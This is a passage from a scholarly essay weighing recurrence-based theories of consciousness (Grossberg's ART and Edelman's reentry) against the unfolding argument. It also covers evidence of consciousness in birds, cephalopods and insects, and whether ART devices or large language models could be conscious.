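The feedback circuit and its copy give the same answers for all 256 possible sequences of flashes and resets over four steps, but the copy has no cells for a fifth step. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch acknowledge that such copies are possible in general if the task has a maximum length, though the copy usually needs many more cells.

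If a whole brain worked in steps of a millisecond, an unfolded copy would need 300 brains' worth of cells for 0.3 seconds of activity and 86.4 million for a day, plus more to pass on changes in the synapses. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that even a few hundred milliseconds might require "supra-astronomical resources". That estimate seems too high for unfolding, but it would be fair for a copy that looks up its answers in a table of every possible history of inputs. For the two-cell circuit, such a table for 20 steps would need more than a trillion entries, whereas unfolding needs only 40 cells.

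The argument requires only that the copy be possible, not practical, so the copy's size does not defeat it. Doerig and colleagues also offer a smaller example, in which an implant without feedback replaces the parts of the brain that process sound. The implant passes on the same pulses as the original tissue, so the patient still describes the sound of rain as music to their ears. They think brains use feedback because it saves space and energy, which would explain why feedback accompanies consciousness in people.

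### Where the argument is weakest

The fourth premise is reasonable at the start of an investigation but not indefinitely. Researchers have already used the perturbational complexity index to suggest that some unresponsive patients may be conscious, which would be unjustified if a brain measurement could never outweigh behaviour.

However, going from patients to an unfolded copy is a much larger step. All the people used to set the index's cut-off had brains full of loops, so Doerig and colleagues are right that this evidence leaves open whether the loops matter or only something that normally comes with them.

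The premises also count against theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep. They argue that global workspace theory escapes their objection because a feedforward network can broadcast information too. But the lookup table would give the same reports without broadcasting anything. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a copy that stores an output for every input history, and argues that equal outputs do not show that two systems have the same mechanism. If identical reports always require the same verdict about consciousness, almost any theory that ties consciousness to what happens between input and output faces the same problem. *When philosophical nuance matters* traces part of the dispute to how finely functions are described, since a theory of recurrence could also count as a theory of function if it described functions in more detail.

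The copy's reports also may not count as evidence of consciousness, because an engineer built it to reproduce what a conscious person would say. A recording of someone crying reproduces the sound of distress, but nobody concludes that the recording is upset, because its cries have a different explanation. Tononi and Koch accept behaviour as a good first guess about consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but the copy did not evolve. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that an unconscious feedforward system could do anything a conscious one does.

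Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this position undermines itself. If a system can report experiences it does not have, reports cannot be trusted, yet such theories start from them. This problem is serious for anyone who thinks that experience has no effect on what people say, but less serious for someone who thinks that a person's experience causes their reports, while an engineer's choices explain the copy's reports.

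### Whether ART can be unfolded

Doerig and colleagues aim the unfolding argument at theories in which recurrence is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Grossberg claims only that resonance is necessary, but he faces the same difficulty. On his theory, an unfolded copy would be unconscious whatever its output, because it would have no resonance.

Grossberg replied in 2020 that ART cannot be unfolded. He accepts that different physical systems can carry out the same single function, but not that they can carry out the same sufficiently rich combination of functions. ART's feedback circuits link consciousness, learning, expectation, attention, resonance and synchrony (CLEARS), and he states that no feedforward network can reproduce them.

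Over any fixed period, an unfolded version of the network can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even if the network learns. In Fuzzy ART, for example, the Left category's prototype changed from 111000 to 110000 after the input 110100. The unfolded version can treat the prototypes as numbers that each block of layers receives, updates and passes to the next block along with the next input. Resets do not prevent this, because a network with a fixed number of categories can reject each one only once during a search. The unfolded version therefore needs enough layers for the longest possible search.

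The full theory uses differential equations instead of separate steps, and *Time consciousness* objects more generally that the unfolding argument assumes discrete moments of time. But Grossberg's computer simulations also advance in small steps, each calculated from the one before. Giving each step its own layer of cells would produce the same results. This unfolded version is accurate enough for the argument if the simulations are accurate enough to support ART.

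Grossberg's claim is true if he means that a feedforward network cannot contain the mechanism. The cells in the unfolded copy never excite each other in both directions, so they cannot resonate in the ordinary sense. But Doerig and colleagues say the same. To answer them, Grossberg would have to deny that the unfolded copy is conscious and explain what evidence could support him.

He could instead say that the copy does resonate, because it calculates the same values in the same order. ART would then be a theory of what the brain computes, and it would escape the unfolding argument, as global workspace theory is supposed to. But consciousness would no longer require an actual loop. Doerig and colleagues allowed for both readings in 2020, when they wrote that the argument may apply "depending on the interpretation of ART".

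### Replies open to Edelman

Edelman died in 2014, so he never answered the argument. He could not have given the ART reply that a copy without loops still has the right process, because his definition of reentry requires an actual two-way exchange.

Edelman could reply that his theory was meant to explain animals, not every conceivable system. Development and experience select the circuits of a real brain, while an unfolded, feedforward copy has no such history and matches a brain only because someone designed it to. This would be a fair restriction on the theory's scope, but the theory then couldn't be used to decide whether the copy is conscious.

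Another reply fits Edelman's views on degeneracy. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded systems tend to respond differently to interference than the originals do, and cannot repair themselves. In the small circuit, destroying F stops the loop from ever outputting "yes", whereas destroying F2 leaves the unfolded copy's first output intact, and a later flash can still activate F3. An experimenter could therefore tell the two circuits apart by damaging them.

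Doerig and colleagues partly answer this. They count electrical and magnetic stimulation as inputs, so an engineer could design a copy that also responds correctly to those. Damage is different because it changes the system itself. But the result of damaging the two circuits would show only that they have different mechanisms, which was already known. Edelman would still need a reason to think that consciousness depends on that difference.

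For both theories, the unfolding argument limits what experiments on brains can prove without invalidating their results. Magnetic pulses to V1 can show that seeing motion depends on returning signals in the human brain, but they cannot rule out that another arrangement of cells could support the same experience.

### Small networks and the hard criteria

If a theory states its mechanism precisely, a very small network may have that mechanism. The ART network with categories for Left and Right needs only nine cells: six for features, two for categories and one to represent the orienting system. With its feature cells connected to light sensors, the network can match, reset and resonate, but few people would call it conscious.

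In 2020, Doerig and colleagues assessed 13 theories of consciousness against four "hard criteria". A theory should explain cases that have both a conscious and an unconscious version, such as masking, withstand the unfolding argument, account for small networks, and specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. They judged that ART does well on masking and on other systems, but has to explain why small networks are not conscious and what distinguishes conscious resonances from unconscious ones.

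Requiring a minimum size would not help, they argue, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one neuron. Requiring complexity would not help either, because very small networks can be complex. If a theory accepts that small networks are conscious, it must explain why a person seems to have only one stream of experience when a human brain contains billions of small networks.

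Grossberg replied that it is unhelpful to classify models like ART as small or large. He emphasized instead that several stages of processing remove uncertainty in a particular order, as when the visual cortex completes boundaries, fills in surfaces and then selects one to act on. This is a better answer than setting a minimum size, because he had reasons for these stages that had nothing to do with small networks. It therefore avoids the complaint, which *Consciousness* repeats, that such additions are arbitrary "curve-fitting". But Doerig and colleagues had already estimated that fewer than 100 neurons could carry out a hierarchy of ART computations. Grossberg has to accept that such a network could be conscious or say what else consciousness requires.

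The criterion relies on intuition, because nobody has evidence about what, if anything, a network of 100 neurons experiences. A theory with a surprising implication about such a network may still be right, but the implication is not evidence for the theory.

Doerig and colleagues judge Edelman more harshly, and less convincingly. They treat his theory as an account of binding and object that binding also happens unconsciously, so the theory cannot distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. This is a reasonable objection to binding as an explanation of consciousness, but the dynamic core hypothesis does draw the distinction, since a neuronal group can fire in the same way inside the core or outside it. Edelman's group also compared seen and unseen gratings during binocular rivalry, the type of case Doerig and colleagues ask for. His theory is more vulnerable to the problem of small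 networks, because it sets no minimum for the complexity of a core.

Grossberg rejected this approach, writing that scientists do not usually make progress by listing criteria. He also wrote that Doerig and colleagues had ignored large bodies of data that he had been explaining for decades, including data on rivalry, masking, crowding (when nearby objects make another hard to identify), the attentional blink and change blindness (when people miss a large change in a scene). His reply is convincing only to the extent that those explanations support his claim about consciousness.

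### What fitting the data confirms

Grossberg's list also includes the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares separated by white lines. People see dark spots where the lines cross, although none are there. Grossberg and Dejan Todorović simulated brightness illusions of this type in 1988. Doerig and colleagues use the same illusion as an example of a phenomenon that does not test theories of consciousness, because the viewer is conscious throughout and only what they see changes, as it would if someone held up two fingers and then five.

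Suppose Grossberg's model of brightness gives a 90 per cent chance that people will see the spots, and a competing model gives 30 per cent. If people do see them, the result favours Grossberg's model by three to one. But it doesn't favour either of two versions of his model, one in which resonance makes the brightness conscious and one in which something else does, because both give 90 per cent. A thousand more results like this would make the model of brightness very well supported, but would not make it any more likely that resonance, rather than something else, makes the brightness conscious.

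The experiments on "ib" and "ba" are more useful to Grossberg, because some of his model's predictions depend on the resonance. But even if the model fits the results well, the resonance could either be the experience or prepare the content for a later process that makes it conscious.

Masking and the attentional blink provide still better tests, since people see the stimulus on some trials and miss it on others. But other theories explain these results too. Supporters of global workspace theory, for example, attribute both effects to a failure to broadcast the stimulus. Fitting the data therefore does not favour ART unless ART predicts some detail that the other theories do not.

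Grossberg's strongest point is that he explains results from vision, hearing, learning and emotion with a small set of equations, which deserves more credit than a separate model for each result. However, he uses some of the same equations for circuits he considers unconscious, including those that control movement. The breadth is therefore good evidence for the equations, but to support the claim about consciousness he needs results that depend on whether a resonance occurs.

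One such experiment would disrupt the exchange between V4 and the parietal cortex after V4 had completed a surface. If people stopped seeing the surface while V4 still represented it normally, this would support a role for the surface–shroud resonance in seeing. If they still saw it, that part of the theory would fail, however many simulations of brightness, depth or colour had succeeded.

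## Which animals and machines would be conscious on each theory

An experiment that disrupted the exchange between V4 and the parietal cortex would rely on people to say what they saw. Animals cannot do this, and a machine that describes its experiences may only be imitating how people talk. To decide whether an animal or a machine is conscious, researchers have to start from a theory or from signs that accompany consciousness in people.

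### Criteria for animals that cannot report

*Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, by Seth, Baars and David Edelman (Gerald's son), starts from signs of consciousness in humans. When people are conscious, fast, low-amplitude activity spreads widely across the thalamus and cortex and changes with the current task. Other mammals have the same kind of activity. According to *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022), the full list of criteria has 17 items: three well-established facts about the brain and 14 further properties.

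Edelman, Baars and Seth, in *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*, asked whether this approach could extend to birds and to cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They proposed looking for brain structures that share an evolutionary origin with those of mammals, for similar patterns of activity, and for new ways to get animals to show consciousness in their behaviour. They concluded that the case was strong for birds but still open for cephalopods.

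A list of conscious animals that starts with humans will tend to favour animals with brains like ours. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* starts instead with the simplest animals that might be conscious, but acknowledges that this requires researchers to agree on the minimum a nervous system needs for consciousness, which they have not done. Grossberg's and Edelman's theories each offer part of an answer.

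### Birds

Edelman and Gally describe reentry as ubiquitous in vertebrate forebrains, which would include those of fish, but they do not conclude that all vertebrates are conscious. In his 2003 paper, Edelman proposed that consciousness arose around the time mammals and birds diverged from reptiles, when many new two-way connections linked perception with value-category memory. He therefore always meant his theory to count birds as conscious.

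Later evidence mostly supports him. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, report that two-way connections run throughout the cortex-like visual areas of birds. They also describe experiments where crows reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus. At the threshold of detection, the crows noticed it about half the time. Neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, fired according to what a crow reported, not whether the stimulus had appeared.

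In the first of these experiments, which Andreas Nieder and colleagues published in 2020, the crow did not know how to give its answer until a later cue appeared. The neurons' earlier activity therefore could not have been preparation for a particular movement, though it could still have reflected a decision rather than an experience. Nobody has yet tested whether the activity depends on feedback. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest testing this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch selected neurons on or off.

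Applying the dynamic core hypothesis also requires evidence about the whole brain. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* notes that birds move between waking, rapid-eye-movement sleep and deep sleep with the same broad changes in brain activity as mammals. This is encouraging, but researchers have not measured the perturbational complexity index in birds. If a crow's score fell in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as it does in people, the case for crows being conscious on this hypothesis would be considerably stronger.

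Grossberg writes in *Towards A Unified Theory of Mind and Brain* that the layered circuits of the cerebral cortex support all higher-order biological intelligence. Birds have similar layers in their sensory areas, but the area whose activity tracked the crows' reports has none. Crows could still be conscious on his theory, because the thought experiment behind ART requires matching and reset but does not mention layers.

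### Octopuses and insects

Edelman and Gally wrote in 2013 that reentry had "rarely, if ever, been characterized in an invertebrate nervous system". They suggested that it might have evolved fairly recently. But the lack of descriptions could also mean that few people had looked for it.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, about two thirds of them outside its central brain. *Cephalopod Behavior* proposes that one part of this brain relays signals much as the thalamus does, while the frontal and vertical lobes integrate them much as the cortex does. It also lists other similarities to vertebrate brains, including nerve fibres that run back to the retina and electrical activity that many neurons produce together. The fibres to the retina are a form of feedback, but they do not show that two brain areas excite each other. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological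 and physiological processes* (Jerath, Crawford and Barnes, 2015) reports that nobody had observed reentrant connectivity in cephalopods, although researchers had identified some possible equivalents of the mammalian structures.

An octopus's arms can control much of their own movement, and some philosophers have suggested that an octopus may be a community of minds rather than a single one. On the dynamic core hypothesis, whether it has one mind or several would depend on how strongly the arms interact with the central brain. If an arm's neurons interacted mainly with each other, they would not belong to the central core and might form a small core of their own. Tononi and Edelman did not discuss octopuses when they stated the hypothesis, so this is an inference.

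Evidence about insects has improved since 2013. In 2023 Michael Winding and colleagues published a map of every connection in the brain of a fruit fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons. The map contains many loops, and the most recurrent circuits include the input and output neurons of the brain's learning centre. Some of these input neurons signal reward or punishment, so the loops connect perception and memory with something like Edelman's value systems.

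Dror Cohen and colleagues found signs of two-way signalling in adult flies in 2018. They recorded from the centre and the edge of the brain at the same time and estimated how well activity in each predicted later activity in the other. The anaesthetic isoflurane reduced the centre's influence on the edge more than the edge's influence on the centre. Studies of people under anaesthesia have found a similar loss of feedback.

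These findings make it hard to maintain that insects lack two-way signalling. Whether insects have reentry depends partly on Edelman and Gally's definition, which requires excitatory neurons that use the transmitter glutamate. In the fly's brain, the main excitatory transmitter is acetylcholine, and glutamate often inhibits. Read literally, the definition would therefore exclude most of the fly's loops. Edelman and Gally were describing vertebrates and probably did not intend this, and nothing else in the theory makes the choice of transmitter important.

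A better reason to doubt that a fly is conscious would be that its loops do not form a complex enough core. But the dynamic core hypothesis does not set a minimum level of complexity, so it cannot settle the question.

### What ART would require of an animal

Grossberg predicts that every brain that solves the stability–plasticity dilemma does so by linking learning, expectation, attention, resonance and consciousness. If he is right, any animal that learns quickly without losing its old memories is a good candidate for consciousness, as long as its resonances include sensory or emotional features. Many animals might qualify. *Cephalopod Behavior* reports that octopuses can learn to distinguish shapes within tens of trials and that honeybees can distinguish human faces.

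However, a brain can protect old memories without an expectation, a match or a reset. A fruit fly's learning centre has about 2,000 cells on each side for representing smells, and a given smell activates roughly 5 per cent of them, or about 100. If the active cells were chosen at random, two smells would share only about 5 cells, so learning about one would leave about 95 per cent of the other's cells untouched.

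According to students' notes on a discussion with Grossberg (Interactive Intelligence, *Meeting #4*, 2022), he accepted that sparse networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting, but added that a network which stabilises its own memories does not need to be sparse. Fast and lasting learning is therefore not enough to show that an animal's brain resonates. Researchers would also need evidence that its feedback follows the matching rule and that a large mismatch causes a reset.

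Grossberg's account of seeing is more demanding because it requires a resonance between V4 and the posterior parietal cortex, areas he describes mainly from work on primates. He presumably means that an animal needs areas that do the same jobs, one completing surfaces and the other directing spatial attention to them. Otherwise his account would imply that crows, which lack both areas, see nothing. Nobody yet knows whether bees have areas that do these jobs.

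### ART in software and hardware

Boeing engineers used ART to search a library of parts while designing the 777 airliner, according to Grossberg's *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (2025). Almost nobody would think their program was conscious, and Grossberg's rule about features gives a reason to agree, because the program sorted descriptions of parts and had no feature detectors driven by senses. But someone could connect the same program to a camera, so it also matters whether an ART program resonates at all.

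A program that uses the three fuzzy ART formulas does not resonate, because the formulas compute the result of a resonance without the exchange of signals that would produce it.

A simulation of ART's differential equations comes closer because it calculates that exchange, but the activities are numbers that a processor updates in a computer's memory. In a purpose-built circuit, physical signals could circulate between the two levels. The Boeing team built ART hardware of this general kind, using both light and electronics.

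If resonance is a physical process, only the hardware could resonate. If it is a pattern of computation, the simulation could too. Grossberg's statements do not settle which he means:

- In 2019 he wrote that SOVEREIGN2, his planned artificial agent, would have resonant states that "in humans support consciousness". This leaves open what they would support in a machine.
- In 2020 he denied that different physical systems can carry out the same sufficiently rich combination of functions, which counts against software.
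- In 2025 he wrote that chips and mobile robots could embody his models, and that his paper explains how "humans, and neural network models thereof, learn to consciously see".

By the last statement, Grossberg probably meant that some networks model conscious seeing, although taken literally it means that they see consciously. He could clarify his position by saying whether a robot with a camera and a surface–shroud resonance would see, and whether it would matter if the resonance ran in software.

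### Edelman's conditions for a conscious artefact

Edelman's group did not claim that the Darwin devices were conscious. In 1992 Edelman saw no reason in principle why people could not one day build a conscious artefact. In a 2011 chapter, he and three colleagues argued for studying consciousness with brain-based devices, but still treated a conscious machine as a future possibility.

Edelman's theory implies that a conscious machine would need values, a body to explore the world with, a value-category memory linked to its perception by reentry, and a complex dynamic core. Darwin VIII had values, a body and reentrant connections, but no separate memory of past scenes, so by this standard it was not conscious.

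In 2008 Eugene Izhikevich and Edelman described a much larger simulation of the thalamus and cortex, with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. Unlike the earlier devices, it stayed active without any input, and it produced rhythms like those of a real brain. Edelman told *Discover* magazine in 2009 that the simulation had some of the properties necessary for a conscious artefact. But it had no body, so its activity could not draw on a history of its own.

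Both Darwin VIII and the larger simulation ran on ordinary computers. Edelman insisted that the brain is not a computer, but he seems to have thought that a simulated nervous system could contribute to a conscious artefact if it controlled a real body. He did not fully explain why simulated reentry should contribute to consciousness when other computation does not.

Edelman also thought that an artefact would need language, so that it could report its experiences and people could test it. This test was more reasonable when no machine could talk fluently. Large language models, which learn to predict human-written text, can now describe the taste of wine without having a body or ever having tasted it. They can therefore pass the test without meeting most of the conditions it was supposed to confirm. A report would be better evidence if it came from a machine that had learned to talk about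 its own perceptions without first reading what people say about theirs.

### ChatSOME and large language models

Grossberg's 2025 paper proposes ChatSOME (Self-Organizing MEaning), a machine that would learn language much as a child learns it from a teacher. The teacher draws the child's attention to part of a scene and says, for example, "Watch mommy throw the ball". The child forms two-way links between the words and both what they see and how they feel about it. Grossberg explains the design mostly in words and relies on earlier papers for the equations and simulations.

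He contrasts it with ChatGPT and other large language models, which he says have no values, intelligence or goals and do not know what they are talking about. As evidence, he cites a test in which leading models scored below 5 per cent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This evidence is out of date. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems the month his paper appeared, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics.

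Mathematical ability would not show that a model is conscious, so it does not defeat Grossberg's broader argument. He also points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are feedforward, and that what engineers call "attention" does not follow the ART matching rule. This objection does not depend on the models' performance. His complaint that their words lack perceptual meaning is harder to assess, because many models now learn from pictures and sound as well as text. They still do not learn as a child does, by sharing a scene with someone and caring about what happens in it.

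### Whether writing one word at a time is recurrence

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Later runs can reuse stored results from earlier tokens, but each layer draws only on results from the layers below it. The chosen token is therefore the only thing that returns from the top of the stack to the bottom, and it carries at most about 17 bits of information if there are 100,000 possible tokens.

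Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues considered systems like this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), using 14 indicators drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness. An AI system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single indicator is decisive. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They published a revised account of their method in 2025.

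One indicator of consciousness, based on Lamme's recurrent processing theory, is algorithmic recurrence in the parts of a system that process its input. A program has algorithmic recurrence if it repeatedly applies the same operation to its own earlier results. The hardware does not need physical loops, because Butlin, Long and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Grossberg may not accept this assumption, and Edelman's definition of reentry is hard to reconcile with it.

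Language models arguably have this kind of recurrence, because each run applies the same network to a text that includes the model's earlier output. Chalmers noted in 2023 that recycling outputs in this way gives a model a limited form of recurrence. This recurrence has become more important since then, because many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and can correct a mistake they made hundreds of words earlier.

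But Lamme's theory concerns signals that return while a perception is forming. A typical transformer processes a sentence or picture in a single upward pass through its layers. Its written output feeds back in only afterwards, which is more like a person rereading their notes than V4 sending signals back to V1. Writing word by word is therefore recurrence in a broad sense, but not clearly the kind that the indicator describes.

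Feeding a token back into a language model is even less like resonance, because the token becomes one more piece of input to the next run and does not prolong the activity that produced it. The model's probabilities for the next token are something like an expectation. But when an unlikely word appears in someone else's text, no vigilance test suppresses the model's current interpretation and starts a search for another. The model may revise that interpretation, but through the same upward pass as before.

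A language model feeding its output back in as input is not reentry, because its top and bottom layers run one after the other instead of stimulating each other at the same time, and only a single token returns to the bottom at each step.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a language model to feed the final layer's whole pattern of activity back in as its next input, without turning it into a word first. This is much closer to recurrence in the brain. The model would still not meet Grossberg's criteria for consciousness, because the returning pattern is not an expectation that the input can fail to match. It would not meet Edelman's either, because the first and last layers are still active in turn, not at the same time, and the model has no body or values of its own.
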